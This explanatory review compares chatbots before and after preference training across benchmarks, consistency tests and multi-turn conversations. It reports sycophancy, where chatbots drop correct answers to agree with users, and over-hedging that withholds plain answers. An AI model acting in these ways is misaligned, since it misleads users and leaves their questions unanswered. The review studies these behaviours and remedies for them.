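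Tomatopuree also counted ignored instructions and broken constraints as types of hallucination. The contractors rated these separately from hallucination, which makes the results easier to interpret. InstructGPT seems to have attempted the right task more often than the SFT model, but also to have added more unsupported information to its answers.

Eminorhan read the chart correctly, though Goldberg's argument doesn't apply to tasks that supply a text. But the chart doesn't prove that RLHF increased hallucination, because PPO training started from a different SFT model, which may have hallucinated more than the SFT baseline.

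If RLHF was responsible, one likely reason is the length of the answers. The contractors' demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts they wrote themselves and 39 for customers' prompts, so a model that imitates them has little room to invent anything. If each sentence had a 4% chance of containing something invented, about 8% of two-sentence answers would contain a hallucination, compared with 18% of five-sentence answers. These rates are close to the published ones, but this is only an illustration, because Ouyang and colleagues did not adjust the ratings for length.

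The contractors' instructions may also have contributed. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked answers for the reward model, but truthfulness above helpfulness on most tasks in the final ratings. The reward model could therefore have learned to favour helpful answers with invented details, which the contractors later marked as hallucinations.

### Short and uninformative answers

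In a separate test of toxicity, three 175-billion-parameter models continued sentence openings such as "The hazing got the team suspended for an entire year, so". Contractors rated each continuation for toxicity and for continuity, meaning how plausible it was as the next piece of text. On the continuity scale, 1 meant that nobody would ever write such a thing on the internet, and 7 meant an excellent continuation.

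The SFT model was the least toxic of the three, but it also had the lowest continuity, and the contractors liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have produced "very short or degenerate responses". An almost empty response contains little that could be toxic, so the same fault could explain the low toxicity.

This result may not show that preference training fixes broken output, because the RLHF model tested was PPO-ptx, which kept learning from pretraining text throughout PPO. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is the skill the continuity score measures. Without a score for plain PPO, we can't tell whether the comparisons or the pretraining text made the difference. Continuing a sentence is also a different task from answering a request, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure continuity on customers' prompts.

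Results on TruthfulQA also suggest that the SFT model often failed to give a useful answer. This benchmark has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer like "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included six example questions and answers.

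| Model | True (%) | True and informative (%) | True but uninformative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 3.3 |
| SFT | 51.5 | 27.1 | 24.4 |
| PPO | 75.5 | 75.2 | 0.3 |
| PPO-ptx | 71.2 | 68.9 | 2.3 |

SFT made true answers much more common, but nearly half of them were uninformative. As a result, the share of answers that were both true and informative was barely higher than GPT-3's. Almost all of the PPO model's true answers were informative.

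The benefit depended on the size of the model and on the kind of RLHF:

| Parameters | SFT, true and informative (%) | PPO, true and informative (%) | PPO-ptx, true and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26.7 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 25.3 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Both kinds of RLHF model improved with size, while the SFT models hardly did. At the smallest size, mixing in pretraining text removed most of the gain from RLHF, leaving PPO-ptx only about two points better than SFT.

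The prompt also made a large difference. With instructions to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the largest PPO model gave true answers 94% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 59% of the time. The SFT model's figures were 85% and 21%. Both models declined to answer more often with this prompt, but the increase was much larger for the SFT model.

These scores probably exaggerate the benefits of RLHF, because other language models did the grading. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the PPO models' gains. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant, though the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that InstructGPT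 gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but changed this to "more often" in the published version.

### Hedging instead of answering

RLHF also seems to have introduced a different way of not answering. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict what will happen". It discussed the size, weight and density of the cannonball, the distance and the material of the pumpkin, and gave the obvious answer, that the cannonball might completely obliterate the pumpkin, only at the end. GPT-3's reply was worse, because it included the false claim that pumpkins are strong magnets.

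Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this over-hedging arose partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about uncertainty. Contractors may therefore have preferred answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to score them higher. The researchers did not test this by training another model on rankings made under different instructions.

A second example fits their explanation. The prompt was a request for a simple account of what causes the "anxiety lump" people feel when stressed. In the demonstration, the contractor directly attributed the lump to muscle tension in the throat. InstructGPT's answer was that a variety of factors might be involved, including stress, the body's protective mechanisms, biological predispositions and the environment, but it never explained the lump. The hedging can't have come from the demonstration for that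 prompt, although other demonstrations may have been more cautious.

Hedging could also hide a failure to notice that a question made no sense. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said there was no clear answer, then offered several theories about the benefits, adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mistake to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. They expected that deliberately looking for prompts that cause hedging or this kind of mistake, and training on them, could greatly reduce both problems.

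## Later chatbots compared before and after preference training

Since InstructGPT, developers of open models have increasingly published scores for each stage of training, and often the model from each stage as well. Their comparisons cover a wider range of models than OpenAI's did, but most rely on AI judges and automatic tests, and few directly count off-topic answers.

### Llama 2-Chat and Zephyr

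Meta refined the SFT version of Llama 2-Chat over several rounds of RLHF in 2023. It used PPO and rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best-scoring of several sampled answers. Touvron and colleagues stress that Meta kept collecting new comparisons as the chatbot improved, because a reward model is only reliable on answers like those it was trained on.

Judged by reward-model scores, the worst answers disappeared as the distribution of scores moved upwards from the SFT version through successive RLHF versions. For a chatbot that occasionally answers badly, the distribution is more informative than the average, which can rise because good answers got better while failures stayed just as common. But RLHF trains the chatbot to raise a reward model's scores, so higher scores are weak evidence that people would see the same improvement. A low score can also mean that an answer was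 unsafe or inaccurate rather than off-topic.

Zephyr, also from 2023, went through SFT and then DPO. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that models like Zephyr did well in chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval but lagged in maths and in following precise instructions. This is the pattern one would expect if preference training improves how answers come across more than how well they follow the request.

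Researchers can now check this on many pairs of models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public SFT and DPO versions of Zephyr and of models in the Tülu and Olmo families. The developers of Instella-MoE have released a model from every major training stage, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

### Chat scores and precise instructions

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI developed both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and Olmo 3 from the institute's own. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the last stage, Tülu 3's rewards come from programs that check answers, while Olmo 3's also include an AI judge's scores for general chat.

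Two of the tests, AlpacaEval and IFEval, are useful to compare. The AlpacaEval win rates are again corrected for length. IFEval uses prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". The scores come from Lambert and colleagues and from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | AlpacaEval after SFT (%) | AlpacaEval after DPO (%) | AlpacaEval after RL (%) | IFEval after SFT (%) | IFEval after DPO (%) | IFEval after RL (%) |
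|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

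DPO raised every model's AlpacaEval score by 7 to 28 points. On IFEval, however, the smallest Tülu 3 model gained 8 points, three models barely changed, and both Think models got worse. Tülu 3 70B's AlpacaEval win rate nearly doubled, while its IFEval failure rate fell only from 17.9% to 17.4%.

Some of the small differences are probably noise. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests, a model's score typically varied by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval. They also report slightly different IFEval scores for Think 32B in another table, where the drop after DPO is 1.4 points instead of 3.3. The AlpacaEval gains are far too large to be this kind of noise.

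Tülu 3 8B provides the strongest evidence for preference training in the table, since its failures on IFEval fell by almost a third. However, the prompt pool for Tülu 3's preference comparisons included about 85,000 prompts with precise requirements like those in IFEval. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on such prompts, which further SFT could also have provided.

The later reinforcement learning improved IFEval scores for all seven models, especially the two Think models. This is unsurprising because its training prompts included checkable constraints. A much longer run on Think 32B raised IFEval to 93.8%, but AlpacaEval fell back to 69.1%, the same as after SFT, so the finished chatbot's AlpacaEval score doesn't show the effect of DPO.

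Improvements on IFEval can also fail to carry over to another language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares a model for Indian languages before and after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 66.4% to 82.8% on IFEval but fell from 52.7% to 50.6% on a Hindi version of the test.

Neither IFEval nor AlpacaEval measures off-topic output directly. If a user asked for three paragraphs about the moon landing, IFEval's paragraph count would pass three paragraphs on another subject and fail an excellent explanation in four. IFEval is better at detecting whether a model overlooks part of a request or keeps writing after the answer is complete. An AlpacaEval judge can penalise an off-topic answer, but win rates also reflect tone and layout.

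### The same question before and after DPO

In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert asks two versions of Tülu 3 70B, "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version answers in four plain paragraphs, totaling about 290 words. It defines the term and lists kinds of feedback, then covers the difficulty of designing a reward, the benefits of human guidance, and a few challenges and applications.

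The DPO version's answer is nearly twice as long, at about 540 words. After two introductory paragraphs, it has five numbered points with bold headings, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. Lambert says the two answers contain similar information and that DPO mainly added structure, formatting and length.

The answers also differ in content. The SFT answer mentions "preferences between actions" once, in a list. The DPO answer explains that people compare pairs of outcomes and that the system infers a reward from their choices, which is much closer to how developers train chatbots. It also adds a point, probably unnecessary for the user, about a related technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

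Both answers are on topic. A judge might prefer the DPO version for its explanation of comparisons, or simply because it looks more thorough.

### Length and style

Preference training makes answers longer partly because people like longer answers. Lambert explains that developers train models to match the average preferences of many people, and that the average user tends to find longer answers more thorough, helpful or trustworthy, at least when reading quickly.

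This made early results hard to interpret. Lambert describes a series of papers from around 2023 and 2024 in which small models appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, even though they had few users and were unreliable in general use. The developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported that DPO improved human preference ratings but worsened benchmark scores.

AlpacaEval corrects for bias from answer length, but not from headings, lists or a friendlier tone. To the extent that this correction works, the large AlpacaEval gains for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 can't be due simply to longer answers, but they could still be partly due to style.

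Olmo 3's developers tried to remove the bias from the training data instead. In a fifth of the pairs ranked by an AI judge, the preferred answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn data, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting models wrote shorter answers and scored lower on some maths tests, but the developers almost always preferred these models in informal trials. The models also improved more steadily during the later reinforcement learning.

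DPO changed more than Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's style. The model's score rose from 65.1% to 79.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers, and from 51.0% to 69.3% on BigBenchHard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A wrong answer would have failed however well it was formatted. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out more of the working, since Ettinger and colleagues found that maths scores increase with response length.

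### How the choice of pairs affects the result

Ettinger and colleagues also applied DPO to one early 7B SFT model using different sets of comparisons. Because every run starts from the same model, the results show how much the effect of preference training depends on the data. The average covers nine tests, including the two shown.

| Comparisons used for DPO | AlpacaEval (%) | IFEval (%) | Average (%) |
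|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.8 | 83.2 | 51.9 |
| Older set from OLMo 2 | 35.2 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| New answers ranked by an AI judge | 47.5 | 80.8 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 47.0 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer preferred to small model's | 46.1 | 78.6 | 57.6 |
| Final two sets combined | 49.8 | 83.0 | 60.4 |

All five sets improved the overall average and the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how much a judge likes a model's answers. Only the older OLMo 2 set improved the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model does exactly what a prompt requires, and that set produced the smallest gain on AlpacaEval. Training a model to prefer a large model's answers to a small model's nearly doubled its AlpacaEval score but lowered its IFEval score by almost 5 points.

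The new judge-ranked set gave disappointing results at first, apparently because most of the models supplying answers were good, so the answers in each pair differed little in quality. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average by 2 points. Pan and colleagues had found that the quality of the preferred answer mattered more than that of the rejected one. Both results can hold if the pairs need good preferred answers and clearly worse rejected ones.

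For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues also ran something close to the control experiment that most comparisons lack. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, made the SFT model worse. They then tried DPO on pairs with answers from Qwen3 32B as the preferred half and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half. This improved most of the scores, although not IFEval.

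They conclude that the SFT model had learned nearly all it could by imitating answers of that quality, but could still learn by comparing them with bad ones. This is good evidence that comparisons can teach a model something that demonstrations don't. However, this model had already been trained on more than two million demonstrations, so the finding may not apply to chatbots with less or poorer SFT data.

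### Apertus 1.5

Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5, a more recent family of open models, in 2026. Its developers put reinforcement learning before preference training. They also tested several kinds of training on the same 8B SFT model (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). Multi-IF extends IFEval-style instructions to multi-turn conversations and other languages.

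| Training after SFT | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DPO on fixed answers | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| DPO on fresh answers | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then DPO on fresh answers | 89.6 | 84.5 |

The fixed answers came from 24 other models. For the fresh ones, the chatbot wrote eight answers to each prompt, an AI judge scored them for helpfulness, and DPO used the best and worst. DPO on these fresh answers cut failures on IFEval by about 30%, as much as reinforcement learning with programs that check the constraints. DPO on the fixed answers made no difference.

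A program does the final marking, so the AI judge's bias toward longer or better-presented answers can't explain this result. It is some of the clearest evidence that preference training can make a model follow requests more closely, at least when the model learns from its own answers. Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from other models, which may help explain its weak IFEval results.

Training on fresh answers alone worked less well for the 70B model. It led to short, brittle responses, so the developers ran DPO on fixed answers before switching to fresh ones. The table shows the main stages for both sizes. GPT-4.1 judged all AlpacaEval answers.

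| Model and test | SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| 8B, IFEval | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| 70B, IFEval | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |

The 70B model's AlpacaEval score more than doubled after DPO, but its IFEval score fell by a point. The average length of its chat answers nearly doubled, from 253 to 495 tokens. Xu and colleagues label the released models' AlpacaEval scores as length-controlled, but not these, so longer answers may account for some of the increase.

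The 8B model then went through a short extra training stage that used written feedback instead of comparisons. A judge model suggested how to bring each answer closer to a published charter of principles, and training moved the chatbot's answers toward those it would have given if it had seen the suggestions. Although the prompts were about safety, the model's AlpacaEval score rose by another 10 points, while its IFEval score rose by only 0.4. A large improvement in chat scores therefore doesn't require comparisons, and it may reflect little improvement in following instructions.

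Xu and colleagues also report how often each model produced "degenerate outputs", a much more direct measure of outright failure than a win rate. During preference training, the rate fell by about two thirds for both models, from 1.7% to 0.6% for the 8B model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the 70B model.

The models had already been through reinforcement learning, so 10.6% is not the failure rate of an SFT-only chatbot. Reinforcement learning had shortened the 70B model's answers and may have caused some of its degenerate answers. "Degenerate" usually refers to broken text, such as endless repetition, so the figures give little information about fluent answers to the wrong question.

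Broken text can also lower scores on instruction-following tests. In a separate SFT experiment, Xu and colleagues trained 8B models with and without written-out reasoning. When the model trained with reasoning wrote it out during the tests, about a quarter of its reasoning texts became repetitive and never finished, which was the main reason it scored 12 to 14 points lower on IFEval and Multi-IF. Where preference training reduces such failures, it can raise IFEval scores without improving the model's understanding of requests.

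### Results less favourable to preference training

The OPT-350M study mentioned earlier had mixed results. Pant tested the base model, the SFT model and two versions trained with DPO, and used the same reward model to score harmlessness on 50 prompts containing words such as "kill".

| Training | Helpful (%) | Harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 42 |
| SFT | 56 | 48 |
| DPO | 46 | 36 |
| SFT, then DPO | 66 | 44 |

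DPO alone did worse than SFT on both measures. This fits the theory that DPO needs a reference model that can already produce reasonable answers, since the base model's answers were sometimes irrelevant, incomplete or empty. The comparison was also unfair to DPO, which updated only a small set of added parameters in one pass through the data, while SFT updated the whole model in two.

SFT followed by DPO produced the most helpful model, but it led SFT alone by only five answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The paper's abstract describes the combined model as the best on every metric, but SFT alone was slightly more harmless. Pant also found many pairs in the training data in which the preferred answer was as harmful as the rejected one or hard to tell apart from it.

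Larger models have sometimes become less safe after DPO too. Tülu 3's average score on six safety tests fell at all three sizes, from 93.1% to 87.2% for the 8B model, 94.4% to 89.0% for the 70B and 87.7% to 85.5% for the 405B. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B dropped from 92.1% to 88.9%, while the 7B version hardly changed. Safety scores don't measure relevance, but the declines show that a model's win rate can rise while the model gets worse at something users care about.

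Sharma and colleagues (2024) found in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback* that much of the apparent gain from preference training disappeared when they ran SFT on a stronger teacher's answers. If a weaker model wrote the demonstrations and a stronger one supplies the comparisons, the chatbot first learns from the stronger model during preference training. The improvement may then come from the better teacher rather than from comparing answers.

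This could affect any recipe that brings in stronger models at the preference stage. For example, some of the answers in Apertus 1.5 70B's first round of DPO came from models with up to 675 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think is a counterexample, because more SFT on the stronger model's answers made it worse, and the same answers helped only when paired with bad ones.

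## Consistency across repeated questions, rewordings and long conversations

Most of the scores above rate one answer at a time, so they can rise without a model's answers becoming more consistent with one another. Studies that compare several answers from the same model show that preference training makes answers to a repeated question more alike. There is much less evidence that it keeps answers stable when a user rewords a question, argues back or talks for a long time. Most methods that have helped with those problems train specifically for consistency.

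### Repeated samples

Touvron and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure how much Llama 2-Chat's repeated answers to the same prompt varied. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short runs of words a text shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt and averages the results. A score of 1 means the answers are identical, and a lower score means they are more varied.

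Self-BLEU compares wording, not meaning. Suppose a chatbot answers "Two astronauts walked on the moon during Apollo 11" and then gives the same sentence with "Three" instead of "Two". The sentences share eight of their nine words, seven of eight two-word runs, six of seven three-word runs and five of six four-word runs. BLEU combines these fractions into a score of 0.86, although the sentences contradict each other. "Armstrong and Aldrin both did" agrees with the first sentence but shares no words with it.

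Touvron and colleagues tested the SFT model and successive RLHF versions on ten factual prompts, such as asking for the capital of a country, and ten creative ones, such as "Write a poem". They sampled 25 answers to each prompt at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. On creative prompts, raising the temperature made the RLHF models' answers more varied, much as it did for the SFT model. But on factual prompts, temperature made less and less difference as RLHF progressed, and the models increasingly gave the same answer each time.

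Lowering the SFT model's temperature would also have made its factual answers more uniform, but it would have made its poems more uniform too. The formula for the model that maximizes the RLHF objective predicts the more selective effect, because under it the relative probability of two answers changes only if their rewards differ. A correct capital should score higher than a wrong one and become more likely at its expense, while two equally good poems keep their relative probabilities.

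The test covered only 20 prompts, and Touvron and colleagues published curves without exact numbers. They also didn't report whether the factual answers were correct.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found a broader loss of variety. They compared SFT and RLHF versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each model, they sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs. They measured diversity in three ways:

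- The number of different word sequences in the outputs, adjusted for length.
- How far apart the outputs were in meaning, according to a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers.
- How often sentences from different outputs contradicted each other, compared with how often one implied the other.

RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of outputs for the same input. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a drawback, since people often want varied output, for instance when writing stories. But the third measure rises when outputs contradict each other, so a decrease in it can also be an improvement. If two summaries of the same Reddit post contradict each other, at least one is probably inaccurate, whereas two stories can give their heroines different jobs without either being wrong.

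On some measures, the RLHF models also gave more similar responses to different inputs. This is harder to count as better consistency, because different requests usually need different answers.

In the same experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models also did better than the SFT models, both on inputs like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. RLHF's advantage on new inputs was clearest when they differed most from the training data. A user who makes varied requests might therefore find an RLHF model more consistent in quality, even apart from the similarity of its answers to a repeated question.

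*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of its finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. This matters for consistency because a model can give one token nearly all the probability at almost every step and still produce contradictory answers. In the Apollo 11 example, the choice between "Two" and "Three" could be the only uncertain step.

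### Why a model can be consistently wrong

Preference training can also make a model repeat the same mistake more reliably. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that RLHF models tend to concentrate their probability on a few likely answers and may lose the calibration that base models often have. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

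Suppose a calibrated model chooses between two answers to each of 100 questions. It gives the more likely answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right for 70 of the questions. Each response then has a 58% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If further training makes the model always give the answer it previously gave 70% of the time, its accuracy rises to 70% and its repeated answers always agree.

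But on the other 30 questions, the model is now wrong every time. Before the training, a user who asked one of these questions ten times would have seen about three answers that differed from the rest, and so had a reason to check. After it, the user would get the same wrong answer all ten times. The training has improved both consistency and average accuracy, but users can no longer notice these errors by repeating the question.

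Unlike the earlier case where judges favoured "three" astronauts, this example doesn't require anyone to prefer a wrong answer.

### Rewordings

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested rewording as a control for their main experiment. They broke 600 instructions into short pieces, rephrased the pieces, and gave each set to a chatbot as a bulleted list. With the lists, 15 chatbots averaged 95% of their scores on the original instructions. The smaller models lost more, with Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku keeping about 92% and OLMo 2 13B keeping 87%.

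These averages may hide inconsistency, because a model could fail different instructions under each wording and still get the same overall score. All the models were finished chatbots, so the test can't separate the effect of preference training from that of size or SFT. It does suggest that stronger models are less affected by harmless rewording.

### Pressure from the user

A question can also come with a hint about which answer the user would like. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, can produce inconsistency because the answer then depends on who is asking.

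Rewarding agreement can cause this directly. Suppose a chatbot, asked who was the second person on the moon, says Buzz Aldrin 90% of the time and Michael Collins 10%. As in the Apollo 11 example, judges who don't know the answer would leave these figures unchanged. But if the user adds, "I think it was Collins," and the same judges prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model may learn to score "Collins" 2 points higher. With β = 0.5, and assuming the remark doesn't affect the reference model, the best possible chatbot would then say "Collins" 86% of the time.

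The same calculation applies if the user objects after hearing the right answer. The chatbot would usually say "Aldrin" at first and then switch to the wrong answer. Judges who knew the answer would prevent this, because a reward gap of the same size in favour of "Aldrin" would raise the probability of that answer to 99.8%, with or without the user's remark.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which sycophancy increased with model size and with instruction tuning, so preference training may not be the only cause. They tested a remedy that treats sycophancy as a consistency problem. If a model answers a question correctly when the user gives no opinion, its own answer can serve as the training target for the same question with an opinion added.

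Their main method is a form of SFT. They recorded the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, then wrote a second version in which the user favoured a wrong option. They trained the model for one pass to give the same answer to the second version.

Another method, activation consistency training, trains the model so that its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, match between the plain prompt and the prompt with the opinion. The match is only over the text both prompts share at the end. Before trying this, Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the plain prompt into the model while it read the prompt with the opinion. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted the user's suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

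They also trained two baselines. The first used DPO, with the model's answer to the plain question as preferred and its answer to the leading question as rejected. The second used SFT on what they call stale data, which are older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

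| Model | Before (%) | SFT on stale answers (%) | DPO (%) | Activation training (%) | SFT on own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

DPO and SFT on the model's own answers used the same kind of target answer, but DPO also used a rejected answer for each target, so comparing the two roughly isolates the effect of the rejected answers. Adding them helped the smallest model a lot, but SFT alone did better on the other four. DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 points worse than it was before training.

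Irpan and colleagues don't explain that drop. It may have happened because Gemini already resisted most suggestions. If so, its two answers to a question would usually have agreed, and unless the researchers filtered out those pairs, DPO would have trained it on accidental differences in wording.

The source of the answers also mattered. On the plain MMLU questions, SFT on stale answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%, while SFT on its own answers left it at 89.1%. Copying the stale answers seems to have made Gemini perform more like a weaker model. Accuracy fell much less for the Gemma models, and it didn't fall at all for Gemma 2 27B.

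Consistency training doesn't show the model which answers are true. If the model answers a question wrong when the user gives no opinion, training on that answer teaches it to repeat the mistake when the user does give one. The experiment tested opinions stated along with the question, so it provides little evidence about how the model responds when a user disputes an answer it has already given.

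Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, study that second situation, but when the user is right to object. They write that models trained only on single exchanges often repeat an error or do worse when told they are wrong. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary SFT on examples of corrections failed to fix this, because training pushed the model towards a correct first answer and it made no meaningful changes on later attempts.

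In their method, a fixed copy of the model attempts each problem several times. After a wrong answer, an automatic reply such as "Incorrect, please try again" prompts another attempt, until the model succeeds or runs out of turns. The conversation's total reward, R, is higher if the model finds the correct answer in fewer turns and lower if it repeats an answer. SFT then trains the model on the final attempts, weighting each in proportion to exp(R / β). With β = 0.5, an attempt from a conversation with a reward of 1 gets about seven times the weight of one from a conversation with a reward of 0.

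The same factor appears in the formula for the best RLHF chatbot, so the weighted SFT aims at the same optimum. Mu and colleagues report that it matched or beat multi-turn reinforcement learning on mathematical and general reasoning, with much less training compute. A program or reference answer determines what is correct, so this is not preference training either.

A good chatbot has to keep a correct answer when a user pushes for a wrong one, but still accept valid corrections. Irpan and colleagues trained only on conversations in which the user favours a wrong answer, and Mu and colleagues only on ones in which the user correctly points out an error. A model trained only on the second kind could learn that any objection means it was wrong, so it would need examples of both to learn when to change its answer.

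### Instructions that fade during a conversation

Early RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat often forgot an instruction a few turns after receiving it. A user might ask the chatbot to keep its replies short or to act as a public figure, and it would comply at first and then return to its usual style. Touvron and colleagues fixed this with a supervised method called Ghost Attention, which works as follows:

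1. Take a conversation with several turns and choose an instruction that should apply throughout, such as "Act as Napoleon".
2. Add the instruction to every user message, so that the chatbot always has a recent reminder.
3. Have the latest RLHF model write a reply, which should follow the instruction because of the reminder.
4. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce that reply from the edited conversation, setting the loss to zero for all earlier turns so that it doesn't learn from replies that may not fit the instruction.

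The model thus learns to follow an instruction given once as it would if the user repeated it in every message. The training instructions concerned hobbies, languages and public figures. Touvron and colleagues combined them at random and shortened half of them, for example to "Figure: Napoleon". They used Llama 2-Chat to generate the hobbies and figures, so that it wouldn't be trained to play someone it had no information about.

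To test the method, people gave the chatbot a hobby or identity in the first message and later asked questions about it, such as "What is your name?"

| Turn | Correct without Ghost Attention (%) | Correct with Ghost Attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 |

The trained model also followed some instructions unlike those in its training, such as always answering with a haiku. But the perfect scores cover only hobbies and public figures, in conversations of fewer than about 4,000 tokens.

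The table doesn't include the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether RLHF caused the forgetting, but RLHF did not prevent it. One likely reason is that the conversations in Meta's comparisons, which eventually numbered 1.4 million, averaged only about four turns, so judges rarely saw whether the chatbot still remembered an instruction much later.

Like the later consistency training, Ghost Attention has the model answer an easier version of a prompt, then trains it to give the same answer to a harder version. The harder version omits the reminders in Ghost Attention and includes the user's wrong opinion in consistency training against sycophancy.

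### Getting lost when details arrive gradually

In their main experiment, Laban and Hayashi tested what happens when a user reveals a request bit by bit. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will need to have 60. In the conversational version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

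In one example, a user asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour, and mentions only later that 8 melt every hour. A chatbot that answers before it is told about the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. The chatbot then has to abandon its earlier answer, and many failed to do this.

The 600 instructions covered six tasks, including writing code, querying databases, solving maths problems and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of information per turn. Each of the 15 chatbots attempted each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. From the ten scores for an instruction, Laban and Hayashi calculated two figures:

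aptitude = the 90th percentile score

unreliability = the 90th percentile score − the 10th percentile score

Two chatbots that both score 90 on a good run have the same aptitude. If one scores 80 on a bad run and the other scores 30, their unreliability is 10 and 60, respectively.

When details arrived gradually, average performance was 39% lower than when the full instruction was given at once. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the chatbots could often still do the task, but their results varied widely between attempts. For the same instruction, the gap between a good run and a bad one averaged about 50 points.

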